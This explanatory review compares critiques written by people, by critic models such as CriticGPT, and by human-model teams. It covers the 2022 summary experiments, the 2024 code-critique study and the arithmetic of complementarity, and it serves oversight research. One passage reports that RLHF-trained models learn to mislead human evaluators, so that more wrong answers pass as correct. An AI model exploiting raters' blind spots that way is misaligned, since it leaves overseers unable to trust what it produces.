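# Human-plus-model critique teams compared with unassisted people and models alone

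## How critiques by people, models and teams are compared

A critique is a written list of what is wrong with an answer. It usually contains several criticisms, each about one passage. A critique of a large language model's answer can come from a person, from a second language model trained or prompted to write critiques (a critic model), or from a team, in which a person writes the final critique while seeing the critic model's output. Since 2022 researchers have compared these arrangements, first on summaries and then on short computer programs. They ask whether the team writes better critiques than the person alone, and whether it writes better ones than the model alone. The answers can differ, and both depend on what "better" means.

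### Why raters need help

The demand for critiques comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to turn a raw language model into an assistant such as ChatGPT. Human raters score several answers to the same question against each other. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those scores, and then adjust the assistant so that its answers earn high predicted scores. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) points out that RLHF takes advantage of the fact that judging an answer is typically faster and easier than writing an ideal one. But the assistant also learns from the raters' mistakes. If raters regularly overlook some kind of error, training won't remove it, and will favour it where it makes an answer look better.

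Errors get easier to overlook as answers improve. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), ChatGPT's mistakes become subtler as the model becomes more accurate, which the company calls a fundamental limitation of RLHF. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues asked people to look for flaws in summaries by models of different capability. People found nothing to criticise in fewer than 15% of the weakest models' summaries and in over 30% of the strongest models'. Part of that gap must be real improvement, so it doesn't prove that people were missing more. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) gives more direct evidence because it counts only wrong answers. It reports that after RLHF on a question-answering task, the share of wrong answers that human evaluators passed as correct rose from 41.0%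 to 65.1%. On a programming task, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

A critic model could help because checking a flaw that someone has pointed out takes less work than finding it. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a bug in a program, and compare this to problems in computer science whose solutions are quick to verify but may be slow to discover. The rater only has to recognise the bug once the critic points it out.

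Human raters are no longer the only source of reward. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a common setting in which a rule checks each output against a stored answer or a set of tests, and another in which a learned model applies criteria derived from human judgements. Critiques matter most where no such rule or test exists. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) argue that oversight still ends in human judgement, and that the outputs people have to judge become longer and more complex with each generation of models.

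It is unclear how much laboratories use critic models to help their raters. In June 2024 OpenAI announced that it was starting to integrate models like CriticGPT, which critiques ChatGPT's code, into its rating process. Yet *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such oversight methods in production. OpenAI has deployed a critic for programmers. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe a model that reviews every code change the company's engineers propose, and they add that CriticGPT was not suitable for deployment. But deciding whether to fix a bug is a different task from deciding which answer deserves the higher score, so this deployment doesn't show how much critics are used to help raters.

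### Three arms and two tests

Experiments on critiques compare up to three conditions: a person alone, a model alone, and a person working with a model. In the CriticGPT study, the people were contractors from the pool OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took a median of about fifty minutes over each critique. In the team condition, contractors started with a form pre-filled with the model's critique and could delete, edit or add criticisms. Contractors then rated four critiques of the same answer side by side, without knowing who or what had written them, and nobody rated their own. Saunders and colleagues used a looser arrangement, in which people saw a list of suggested criticisms next to the summary they were critiquing and chose which to adopt.

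The results for unassisted people deserve some suspicion because they show what a particular group of paid contractors can do in the time they take. McAleese and colleagues say that it is surely possible to find people who would outperform their models. A stronger group would make both of the following tests harder to pass.

A team can be better than the unassisted person, or better than whichever of its two members does better alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) call the first human augmentation and the second human-AI synergy. Synergy in this sense is also called complementarity. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) requires the team to be more accurate than either member acting independently, and *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) formalizes this as the team's loss being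 strictly lower than the smaller of the two members' losses. If h, m and t are the quality of the critiques by the person, model and team, augmentation requires t > h and complementarity requires t > max(h, m).

Vaccaro and colleagues observe that most people who advocate human-AI teams assume complementarity, since otherwise one could just use the better member. Augmentation, which only means that the team beats the person alone, is still worth having where law, ethics or safety requires a person to take part, but it is a much easier test. Across 106 experiments, the 2024 analysis found that teams beat people alone by an average of 0.64 standard deviations and fell 0.23 short of the better member. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise on newer experiments with generative AI and found an average gain of 0.53 and a shortfall of 0.35. The newer shortfall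 rests on just 171 measurements, against 1,955 for the gain, because few experiments measured the AI alone. About 85% of the measurements in the 2024 analysis came from tasks in which people chose among fixed options, which is unlike writing a critique. These averages are therefore a reason to keep the two tests apart, but they are a poor guide to which of them a critique team will pass.

The conclusion drawn from an experiment can depend on the choice of test. In its announcement, OpenAI compared its teams mainly with unassisted people and reported success. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, stressed that in the same study the team could not outperform the AI alone. Both can be right, because a critique can be better in one respect and worse in another.

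### What raters measure

McAleese and colleagues asked raters several questions about each critique, each answered on a scale from 1 to 7. They explain this choice by the difficulty of comparing a critique that correctly describes a serious bug but also makes a false claim with one that raises two quibbles and gets nothing wrong.

| Measure | What the rater judges | Effect of one more criticism |
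|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Whether the critique leaves out no clear and severe problem | Can only help |
| Critique-bug inclusion | Whether it mentions one particular bug known in advance | Can only help |
| Nitpicks | Whether it has at least one true but trivial criticism | Can only hurt |
| Hallucinated bugs | Whether it reports at least one problem that does not exist | Can only hurt |
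| Overall preference | How good it is relative to the critiques beside it | Either |

Measuring critique-bug inclusion requires a bug that the experimenters already know about. CriticGPT's two test sets are Human Inserted Bugs, which contractors planted in ChatGPT's code, and Human Detected Bugs, which are natural model errors that an earlier rater had caught. Raters saw a description of the known bug, and they agreed with each other more on whether a critique included it than on the other questions.

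Comprehensiveness is a less exact measure. It resembles recall, the share of all real problems that a critique finds, but nobody has a full list of those problems. Raters cannot mark a critique down for omitting a flaw they cannot see, and critiques are needed because people miss flaws.

For overall preference, raters were instructed to favour accurate, comprehensive and concise critiques that avoid nitpicks. The study converts their comparisons into Elo scores. A critic with score R_A beats one with score R_B with probability 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)), so a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons. Raters often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall, and style affects the score, so a preference rate is weaker evidence about bugs than critique-bug inclusion is.

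These questions don't cover whether a critique explains how to fix the answer. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) covers this separately by requiring critiques to be constructive as well as accurate and complete.

An example from McAleese and colleagues clearly shows the conflict in the table's last column. The task was to write a Python function that opens a file only if it lies inside the directory "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path starts with "/safedir", which is insecure because a path such as "/safedir_old/secrets.txt" also passes the check. CriticGPT identified this flaw, but it also criticized the code for opening files only for reading, although the task never asked for writing, and flagged the error messages as possibly revealing sensitive information. In the example's caption, McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that CriticGPT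 overstated the severity of these other issues.

A shorter critique might mention only the path check. If the path check is the known bug, both critiques include it. If the known bug had been in the error messages, only the longer critique would have caught it, and a rater who considers the messages a severe problem will also find that critique more comprehensive. The shorter critique does better on nitpicks and hallucinated bugs, because the longer one's complaint about reading is at best trivial. Throughout their project, McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, and that models that hallucinated bugs more often also caught more real ones. Their unassisted contractors wrote fewer comments than those with a critic's help, so a comparison on comprehensiveness alone partly measures who wrote more.

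One remedy is to combine the two sides in a single number. Precision is the share of a critique's criticisms that are sound, and *PaperCritic* (2026), a project that trains models to review scientific papers, scores reviews by F1, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. F1 treats the two as equally important, which they may not be. Trębacz and colleagues instead weigh the costs of a single criticism:

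value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

If a caught bug saves an hour, checking a criticism takes five minutes and a false alarm wastes ten more, a criticism is worth showing only if it has more than a 21% chance of being correct. A remark about style that saves three minutes and takes five to check isn't worth showing even if it is certainly correct. How much a missed bug or a false alarm matters depends on how the criticism is used. Trębacz and colleagues accepted lower recall in the reviewer they gave to programmers, but put catching mistakes first for automated checks during training. McAleese and colleagues say they do not know the right balance between catching mistakes and avoiding false alarms for raters in RLHF.

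### A simple model of a team

The following arithmetic shows how a team can pass one test and fail the other. The model is only an illustration with invented numbers and does not come from any of the studies.

Let r be the share of the real problems that the model finds. The person reads the model's critique and keeps a share a of its true criticisms and a share f of its false ones. The person also finds a share s of the problems that the model missed. Then

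team recall = a·r + s·(1 − r)

and the number of false criticisms shrinks by the factor f, provided the person adds no false ones.

In a set of answers with 100 real problems, a model with recall r = 0.6 finds 60. Suppose the person keeps 54 of those 60 correct criticisms (a = 0.9), finds 4 of the 40 problems the model missed (s = 0.1), and keeps 40% of the model's false criticisms (f = 0.4). The team's recall is then 0.58, slightly below the model's, but it makes 60% fewer false criticisms. If the same person working alone finds 30% of the problems, the team does far better than the person. Even if the person found no new problems (s = 0) and only deleted criticisms, the team's recall would be 0.54, and it would still pass the test of augmentation by outperforming the unassisted person.

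To exceed the model's recall, the problems that the person adds must outnumber the true criticisms that the person deletes:

s·(1 − r) > (1 − a)·r, or s > (1 − a)·r/(1 − r)

With these numbers, the threshold for s is 0.1 × 0.6/0.4 = 0.15. A person's unassisted skill is a poor guide to s, the share of the model's missed problems that the person finds. If someone who finds 0.3 of all problems alone also found 0.3 of those the model misses, team recall would be 0.66. But they may find a smaller share, because those problems may be hard for people too and because a person with a long list already on the screen may stop looking.

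Whether this team achieves complementarity depends on the measure. Suppose the model makes 60 true criticisms and 40 false ones, while the team makes 58 true and 16 false. The team's precision is then 0.78, compared with 0.60 for the model, and its F1 is 0.67, compared with 0.60. The team beats both of its members on F1 but has slightly lower recall than the model.

The rating form records whether a critique contains at least one hallucinated bug, so experiments that report the share of such critiques can understate how many false claims people remove. A critique with three hallucinated bugs still contains one after a person deletes two. If the person removes each false claim independently with probability 0.6, a critique that began with three has a 78% chance of keeping at least one (1 − 0.6³).

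Some researchers have measured shares of this kind for judgements, though not for critiques. Shi and colleagues report people's accuracy separately for cases the model got right and cases it got wrong, which closely parallels a and s. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found that assisted people gained mainly by adopting correct suggestions, and much less by overriding the model's errors.

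### Where the readings differ

Researchers interpret the evidence in four main ways. Some think a critic model makes people more thorough, so that teams report problems people alone would have missed. Others think teams beat the model because people remove its false claims. Sceptics of teams argue either that the person adds little once the model is the better critic, or that the model's suggestions make people check less, which would raise f and lower s.

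These readings differ on whether better critiques lead to better judgements, as RLHF requires. They also differ on whether the result depends on how the person and the model divide the work. The person may edit a pre-filled critique, or may handle only the cases in which the model has low confidence, an arrangement that Jain and colleagues call hybridisation.

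## The view that a model critic makes people more thorough: the summary experiments of 2022

According to the thoroughness view, a person checking a summary of a long text overlooks things, and a list of suspected problems gives them more places to look. The main evidence comes from Saunders and colleagues, whose contractors reported about 50% more criticisms of a summary when they could see a model's suggestions. Two earlier projects gave human judges machine-written help, but neither asked the judges for critiques.

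### Briefs for fact-checkers and summaries of summaries

In *Generating Fact Checking Briefs*, Fan, Piktus and colleagues (2020) tested whether background information makes amateur fact-checkers more accurate. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, judged whether 500 claims were true, false or somewhere in between, and the researchers compared their verdicts with professionals' verdicts. All the workers had a search bar, and some also received a brief. A model produced each brief by breaking the claim into questions and answering each one from a web search. For the claim that social security was invented at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, the brief covers what social security is, when Franklin Roosevelt introduced it and who invented it.

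The machine-written briefs raised the workers' accuracy by 10% and cut the average time per claim from 8.8 minutes to around 7. Graduate students who volunteered for the same task took about twice as long as the paid workers and were more accurate to begin with. The briefs raised their accuracy by only 4%, though the students finished about 20% faster with them. Fan and colleagues think the volunteers' thoroughness probably explains the smaller gain, which would mean that this kind of help partly replaces care people could have taken anyway.

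Briefs written by people helped most. Yet about 45% of the paid workers who received one never used the search bar, even though accuracy was lower without it. So people can reach better verdicts with help while checking less themselves.

In the second project, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), OpenAI trained a model to summarise whole novels. A program cut each book into about 200 short passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary remained. Human raters compared alternative summaries at every level. Above the lowest level, they judged a summary against the model's summaries of the parts instead of against the book. This help made the task affordable, because having raters read entire books would have cost over 50 times more per data point.

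The raters' judgments depend on the accuracy of the summaries they read. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a character is asked for her hand, and the surrounding chapter makes clear that this means a dance. The model saw only the passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal. A rater one level up, who sees that summary and not the novel, has no reason to object when the next summary repeats the mistake. Wu and colleagues report that errors compound on the way up, and that whole-book summaries scored significantly lower than the summaries at any single step. Their main results compare models and training methods, not raters with and without the partial summaries. The results show that people can supervise a model this way, but not whether the partial summaries made them better judges.

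### How the 2022 experiment worked

Saunders and colleagues ran that comparison on a smaller task. Their model wrote "topic-based summaries", which answer a question about one aspect of a text, such as what a story says about a character. The texts were short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages, mostly news.

The same model wrote both the summaries and the criticisms, so the results don't depend on the critic being more capable than the writer. OpenAI's contractors, known as labelers, first wrote example summaries. The researchers trained a model on these, had labelers criticise its summaries, and trained a new model on those criticisms as well. Labelers then judged whether the new model's criticisms were helpful. The last version learned from about 15,000 human-written criticisms of topic-based summaries and about 42,000 judgements of helpfulness.

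The researchers forced the model to produce a criticism even when a summary was perfect, so they needed some way to sort good criticisms from bad. They asked the model itself whether each criticism was helpful and computed

helpfulness score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

from the probabilities it gave to the two answers.

In the main experiment, labelers wrote as many different criticisms of a summary as they could think of. Half of them worked alone. The others also saw up to eight model-written criticisms. The researchers had generated these with different amounts of randomness, removed duplicates and ranked them by helpfulness score, which the labelers could see. Labelers could click a button to copy a suggestion into their own list and then edit it. They started with an empty list, unlike in the CriticGPT study, where labelers started with a pre-filled critique.

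Each question came with three answers to criticise. The model wrote one, a labeler wrote an honest one, and the same labeler wrote a third with a deliberate flaw that was severe but hard to notice. Six other labelers, none of whom had seen the text before, each criticised one answer either with or without help, so that each of the six conditions had a different labeler. This kept anyone from using what they learned about the text in one condition in another, but differences between labelers added noise to every comparison.

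The unassisted labelers were probably skimming. The researchers picked texts of 2,048 to 3,840 tokens (very roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words) because they expected help to matter more on longer texts, and they told labelers to read only as much as they needed. Labelers had no time limit and were supposed to take long enough to cover every possible criticism at least 90% of the time, but they spent only up to around ten minutes. The suggestions may have worked partly by pointing people to paragraphs they hadn't read.

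The researchers first tried to show that help improves people's choices between two answers. The gains from model-written critiques were within noise, so they switched to having people write criticisms.

### More criticisms, mostly minor ones

Labelers with suggestions found more criticisms of all three kinds of answer. They faulted 78% of the model's own answers, compared with 54% for labelers working alone. They also rated those answers lower, averaging 4.9 instead of 5.6 on a scale from 1 to 7. So the extra criticisms changed people's opinion of the answers, though the lower ratings are an improvement only if the answers deserved them.

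Most of the criticisms in the assisted condition came straight from the model, and labelers edited only 15.3% of the suggestions they used. They used about as many suggestions as the total number of criticisms that unassisted labelers found. If people alone find 1 criticism, and people with help report 1.5, of which 1 comes from the model, then people with help write only about half as many of their own. Some of this drop must be harmless, because there is no point in writing out a criticism that is already on the screen. Some of it could also be people stopping early, and the totals can't separate the two effects.

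However, labelers with help must have used about one suggestion per answer and ignored most of the rest, since unassisted labelers found less than one criticism per answer on average.

An earlier trial in the same project varied the number of suggestions. The last column here divides the time by the number of criticisms.

| Suggestions shown | Criticisms per answer | Minutes per answer | Minutes per criticism |
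|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 ± 0.05 | 6.27 ± 0.31 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 1.06 ± 0.07 | 5.82 ± 0.27 | 5.5 |
| 8 | 1.31 ± 0.08 | 6.26 ± 0.27 | 4.8 |

The first four suggestions added 0.32 criticisms and the next four added 0.25, but the errors are too large to show whether the benefit was tailing off. People given eight suggestions took no longer than people given none, and those given four may have been faster. In the main experiment, each extra criticism was associated with about another minute of work. After allowing for this, the researchers found no appreciable slowdown.

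The researchers also tried to make the suggestions quicker to verify by having the model quote passages from the text to support each criticism. This saved labelers a little under a minute but had no effect on how many criticisms they found. A much cruder aid, highlighting wording shared by the criticism and the text, saved almost as much time. The number of criticisms people find thus seems to depend more on what the model suggests than on how easily they can check it.

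Minor criticisms and complaints that a summary had left something out increased the most. Major and critical criticisms, and complaints about accuracy, increased less. One published example shows how little a suggestion can add. Asked about the responsibilities of the Isle of Man Treasury, the model listed them in one sentence. A labeler working alone gave the answer 7 out of 7. A labeler with help gave it 5 because it didn't mention that the Treasury is the finance department of the Isle of Man's government. The model's own helpfulness score for that suggestion was 0.17.

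A list can grow by 50%, the headline figure, through complaints like the one about the Treasury without covering more of the severe problems that count towards comprehensiveness.

### Planted flaws

A more serious worry about the count is that labelers may have accepted plausible suggestions that were wrong. The experiment cannot rule this out for ordinary answers because, as Saunders and colleagues put it, a valid criticism of a poor answer looks the same as a misleading criticism of a good one.

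The deliberately misleading answers were a way to avoid this problem. The labelers who wrote them had recorded the flaw they planted, usually just one per answer. They then checked whether other labelers' criticisms covered that flaw and judged whether each criticism was valid. A labeler who accepted suggestions at random would gain little on the first measure and do badly on the second.

| On misleading answers | Labeler alone | Labeler with suggestions |
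|---|---|---|
| Planted flaw found | 27% ± 5 | 45% ± 5 |
| Valid criticisms per answer | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 0.96 ± 0.09 |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| All criticisms per answer (calculated) | 0.85 | 1.35 |
| Invalid criticisms per answer (calculated) | 0.23 | 0.39 |

This is the study's best evidence for the thoroughness view. The planted flaws were meant to be severe, the people checking knew what they were, and labelers with help found them more often. The paper describes the gain as 50%, but an increase from 27 to 45 is a gain of two thirds.

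The errors in the table are one standard error, so a 95% interval is about twice as wide. If the two conditions are treated as independent, the difference in planted flaws is 18 points with a standard error of about 7. That is good evidence that help made a difference, but it is consistent with a true gain of 5 points or of 30. Standard errors of this size suggest that the experiment had about a hundred misleading answers. The evidence for a difference in valid criticisms is stronger, at about three standard errors. Labelers with help also found more criticisms that were both valid and new, at 0.24 ± 0.06 per answer against 0.18 ± 0.05, but that difference is smaller than its standard error, so it isn't evidence of a real gain.

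The share of criticisms that were valid was nearly the same with help (71%) as without it (73%), which is evidence against the charge that people were accepting anything. But the share alone can mislead, because people with help made more criticisms overall, including more invalid ones. With help, they made 0.96 valid criticisms per answer, which implies 1.35 in total (0.96 / 0.71), of which 0.39 were invalid. Without help, they made 0.62 valid criticisms per answer, which implies 0.85 in total (0.62 / 0.73), of which 0.23 were invalid. The number of invalid criticisms therefore rose by roughly 70%, while the number of valid ones rose by 55%.

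The model's help added about half a criticism per answer, and about two thirds of the added criticisms were valid. That seems worthwhile if someone will check the list, but much less so if every criticism automatically counts against the answer. People did not remove enough false claims in either condition to make the longer list more accurate than the shorter one.

An answer about the character of a man named Andrew Birkin shows both effects in one critique. The answer's writer had inserted a statement that Birkin moved into a silver bus. The unassisted labeler rated the answer 5 out of 7 and wrote only that it "misconstrues certain details of the text". The assisted labeler rated it 3 and, following a model suggestion with a helpfulness score of 0.87, reported that the text says nothing about moving into a silver bus. But the same labeler accepted another suggestion, scored at 0.10, that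 the answer's last sentence was irrelevant. That sentence said Birkin may be generous because he is a trustee of a children's charity, which is surely relevant to his character.

Assisted labelers found more criticisms on average, but they can also miss problems that a person alone would have found. Another misleading answer included the claim, unsupported by the text, that Azerbaijan's interior ministry prevents criminal offences by judges. The labeler without help missed this and instead criticized the answer for leaving out several official duties. A different labeler, who had help, used a suggestion to catch the false statement but didn't mention the missing duties. Since this is a single case involving two different people, the suggestion may have had nothing to do with the omission.

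### Flaws the model did not put into words

Suggestions can only help with flaws that the model describes. Saunders and colleagues tried to measure how much it left out. They generated two answers to the same question and picked the better one in two ways. In the first, the model scored each answer for whether it contained flaws, without naming any. In the second, the model wrote a criticism of each answer, people judged how valid and severe the criticisms were, and the researchers chose the answer with the less severe criticism.

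Using the model's scores to choose among summaries led to better choices than using its criticisms, which suggests that the criticisms did not convey everything behind the scores. Larger models wrote more helpful criticisms of their own work, even though that work was harder to fault, but the gap between scoring and criticising did not appear to narrow as models got larger.

The researchers think models may have relevant knowledge that they can't or don't express as criticism. But they also point out that a model might recognise from an answer's style which labeler wrote it, and have learned that this labeler tends to make mistakes. It could then score the answer correctly without knowing of any flaw in it. On some artificial tasks, including addition, criticisms did better than scores, perhaps because a perfect checker verified them.

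Either way, the gap limits how much more thorough a critic model can make people. The model can only point them to problems it describes in its written criticisms. They have to find any others through their own reading, and people who were given suggestions wrote fewer criticisms of their own.

### What the comparison can prove

OpenAI said in *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) that evaluators find flaws "much more often" with the model's help, and that this shows promise for supervising AI systems on difficult tasks. A former colleague of the researchers shared the result on the Alignment Forum (*AI written critiques help humans notice flaws*) and called such help a critical step in the most realistic plans for aligning powerful systems.

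OpenAI's first claim holds for summaries. The second is an extrapolation, because topic-based summarisation isn't a difficult task. Saunders and colleagues say that it is not very hard for people to evaluate, and that a positive result on an easy task might not carry over to harder ones. The gains might be larger where people struggle more, since an easy task leaves little room for help to show an effect. But people could check the suggestions here by looking at a text of a few pages. Where checking takes real expertise, they may accept more of the wrong suggestions and reject more of the right ones.

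It is also unclear how much of the gain required a model, rather than a second opinion from another labeler. The critic learned from criticisms written by the same pool of labelers it was helping, and the researchers describe the result as using models to make their labelers more careful. They also think their model was unlikely to produce a criticism that no labeler would have written.

If two labelers working independently each find a planted flaw 27% of the time, at least one of them finds it 1 − 0.73² = 47% of the time. That is almost exactly the rate one labeler achieved with the model's suggestions. This rough estimate probably overstates what a pair would find, because a flaw that is hard for one person is likely to be hard for the other. The model's suggestions may therefore have helped about as much as a second labeler. They also added almost no labeler time, whereas a second labeler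 would have doubled it. The experiment can't confirm this comparison because it had no condition in which people saw each other's criticisms.

The bigger omission is a model-alone condition. The researchers did compare single criticisms by the model and by people, on answers in which people had found flaws, and labelers judged the model's to be helpful substantially less often. This makes the main result more impressive in one respect, since a critic that is worse than the person can still help by noticing some flaws the person misses. But nobody measured how many flaws a list of eight suggestions covers, and comparing single criticisms doesn't establish that.

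Without that number, the experiment fits almost any view of complementarity. In the simple model of a team from earlier, recall is a·r + s·(1 − r). If labelers keep 90% of the model's correct suggestions (a = 0.9) and find the flaws that the model missed at the same rate as unassisted labelers find flaws in general (s = 0.27), a team recall of 45% implies that the model's suggestions contained only 29% of the planted flaws, and the team did far better than either member. If labelers keep the same 90% but find nothing that the model missed (s = 0), the same 45% implies that the suggestions contained 50% of the planted flaws, and the team did worse than the model's unedited list.

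The data to decide between them may already exist. Saunders and colleagues released the planted flaws and the suggestions each labeler saw, so someone could count how often the suggestions already included the planted flaw. That count would settle the question for recall on these summaries, but model critics have changed a good deal since then. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues found that people preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases on naturally occurring errors in code.

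## The view that a team beats the model alone: CriticGPT and the contractors who edited its critiques

A critic model that finds more bugs than a person also tends to report more bugs that don't exist. Supporters of teams think a person can fix this by deleting the false claims, which would leave a critique as comprehensive as the model's but more accurate. The main evidence is the CriticGPT study that McAleese and colleagues published in June 2024, which included the model-alone condition missing from the 2022 experiment. Its teams wrote critiques that were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's and had fewer false or trivial criticisms. It is less clear whether the teams' critiques were better overall, because the study reports no head-to-head comparison with CriticGPT's.

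OpenAI built CriticGPT from GPT-4. The study compares it with ordinary ChatGPT, also a GPT-4 model, which the researchers only prompted to write critiques. Both started from the same saved state of a partly trained model, so they differ because of later training and how the researchers generated the critiques. The results describe what people could add to critic models from early 2024.

### How OpenAI trained the critic

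The researchers trained CriticGPT with the RLHF recipe used for ChatGPT, adding a step at the start, which they call tampering, and a search at the end.

1. A contractor took Python code that ChatGPT had written and edited it to introduce a subtle bug. The contractor then described the bug as if they had caught it while reviewing someone else's code.
2. Critic models wrote three critiques of the altered code. The same contractor rated these alongside a fourth, the "gold critique", which consisted of the contractor's own description of the bug.
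3. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the contractors' overall rankings.
4. They used reinforcement learning to train the critic to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.
5. When they wanted a critique of a new answer, they had the critic generate many candidates and used the reward model to choose among them.

In one example of tampering, a function is supposed to make a list of n empty lists. The correct code creates each inner list separately. The contractor replaces it with `[[]] * n`, which looks equivalent but repeats a single list n times, so anything added to one inner list appears in all of them.

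The researchers gave the contractors access to a critic model and asked them to check that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. They didn't enforce this rule strictly, but they found that it made the bugs noticeably subtler. They twice replaced the model with a newer version during the project.

Planting bugs takes extra work, since ChatGPT already makes plenty of mistakes by itself, but it lets the rater know at least one thing a good critique should mention. A rater who sees unaltered code may be unable to check an obscure claim, may overlook the same problems as the critics, and may choose by style. When McAleese and colleagues trained critics only on comparisons of unaltered code, the critics did much worse, though this result comes from GPT-4 imitating the human ratings and is weaker evidence than the main experiments. Raters who planted the bug were also biased, usually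 scoring their own descriptions higher than an independent rater did.

Dividing the published total lengths of the training data by the average lengths implies about 7,300 altered answers and 5,700 unaltered ones. That is a smaller majority than the paper's text suggests, but CriticGPT still learned mostly from planted bugs. Raters preferred its critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on Human Inserted Bugs, but only about 63% of the time on Human Detected Bugs. Part of the drop probably comes from training mostly on planted bugs and testing on natural ones. Another part must come from how the researchers chose the natural errors. An earlier rater had already caught every one of them, so the test set leaves out the natural errors that people find hardest. This favours people, though CriticGPT still did better.

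Reinforcement learning made the critic much better at finding planted bugs. By a rough extrapolation, prompted ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times as much initial training compute to match it. But the training also made the critic more conservative, and on natural errors it could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT, although it was more precise. McAleese and colleagues found that it had learned to leave out kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs. They think CriticGPT's smaller fine-tuning compute also played a part. In support, they report that CriticGPT beat a version of ChatGPT with a similarly small training budget on both precision and recall.

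The study also complicates the 2022 finding that a model's scores for whether a summary was flawed were more useful than its written criticisms. McAleese and colleagues trained separate models to detect whether code contained a planted bug. In the tenth of cases where the largest detector was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time, so a critic can describe flaws that such a detector misses. The researchers tentatively concluded that the detectors were a poor measure of the model's knowledge.

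### Searching for a longer critique

To make up for the trained critic's caution, the researchers used a procedure called Force Sampling Beam Search. CriticGPT writes a critique by quoting passages of the answer, called highlights, and commenting on each one before quoting the next. The search makes the critic continue when it would otherwise have stopped.

It begins by inserting the mark that opens a quotation, which forces the critic to choose a passage and comment on it. The critic generates four versions of this opening. The reward model scores them and the search keeps the best two. It then strips off their endings, opens another quotation in each, and has the critic generate four continuations of each, which gives eight new candidates. The search runs for four rounds in all. The first round produces four critiques and each of the other three produces eight, for a total of 28. In general,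 the number of candidates is

n × [k × (d − 1) + 1]

where n is the number of continuations (4), k is the number of critiques kept after each round (2) and d is the number of rounds (4).

The search then chooses from all 28 candidates, including the short ones from the first round. It picks the critique with the highest value of

reward score + length modifier × number of highlights

The length modifier is a bonus for each passage criticised. In an invented example, one candidate has two highlights and a reward score of 1.2, while another has four highlights and a score of 0.9. The shorter critique wins by 1.4 to 1.3 if the modifier is 0.1, but the longer one wins by 1.7 to 1.6 if it is 0.2.

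McAleese and colleagues tried four values of the modifier, which produced critiques with an average of two, three, four and five highlights. A laboratory could therefore choose between longer critiques and more cautious ones without retraining the critic. Unless they say otherwise, their results for CriticGPT use the setting that averages four highlights. They also ran the search on ordinary ChatGPT, using the same reward model. This made its critiques more comprehensive, but they never became as precise as CriticGPT's, so the search alone doesn't explain CriticGPT's performance.

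The bonus is the same whether a criticism is true or false, and the forced quotation requires a comment even if nothing else is wrong with the code. Only the reward score counts against false claims, and the reward model learned it from contractors' rankings, so a false claim that sounds right to most contractors can get through the search. A human editor then has another chance to catch it.

### What contractors did with the suggestions

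Contractors in the team condition started from CriticGPT's critique and edited it as they liked. Like contractors working alone, they could consult reference manuals and decline a task. They declined 4% of tasks, mostly because the text wasn't in English or the task was broken.

Contractors often kept CriticGPT's comments unchanged and often deleted them. They reworded comments less often and seldom added new ones. The deletions are good evidence that they read the critiques, since someone who trusted the model completely would have had no reason to delete anything.

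The study doesn't show how well the contractors chose which comments to delete, because it counts deletions without separating true comments from false ones. In the simple model of a team from earlier, deleting true criticisms lowers a and deleting false ones lowers f, so the count combines two different effects. The contractors may have added few comments because CriticGPT left little to find, or because they stopped looking once they had dealt with its list. Either way, the team had few opportunities to cover more than the model did.

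Other contractors from the same pool, who were given a description of the known bug, then rated the critiques blind. More experienced reviewers checked a random sample of the ratings, covering 14% of the median contractor's tasks.

Blind rating guards against favouritism, but not against gaps in knowledge that editors and raters share. If an editor doesn't know enough about a library to recognise a false claim about it, a rater with the same background may also miss the error and count the claim as true. Suppose CriticGPT makes ten false claims and people in this pool can recognise only five of them. An editor who deletes four of those five has removed 40% of the false claims, but a rater who can recognise only the same five will see a drop of 80%. The measured benefit of editing could therefore be too large, and finding out by how much would require better-informed raters.

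Overall preference ratings may also favor CriticGPT, because OpenAI trained it on rankings from this same pool of raters, while an unassisted contractor had no such training. Its critiques may therefore appeal to these raters in ways that have little to do with bugs. The known bugs help with this problem, because a rater with a description of the bug can see whether a critique mentions it, however well written the critique is.

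### Fewer false claims at similar coverage

On Human Detected Bugs, the teams wrote substantially more comprehensive critiques than people alone, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's. People alone wrote the fewest nitpicks and hallucinated bugs, CriticGPT wrote many more, and the teams fell in between. ChatGPT was worse than CriticGPT in both respects.

McAleese and colleagues read some of the human critiques to find out why unassisted contractors had done badly. They blame short reviews most, then gaps in the contractors' knowledge, for example of particular Python libraries, and then the difficulty of the bugs. If they are right about the order, CriticGPT helped people most by giving them a longer list of possible problems. That fits the thoroughness view from the 2022 experiment. The 2024 study adds a comparison with the model alone, in which the person improves the model's critique.

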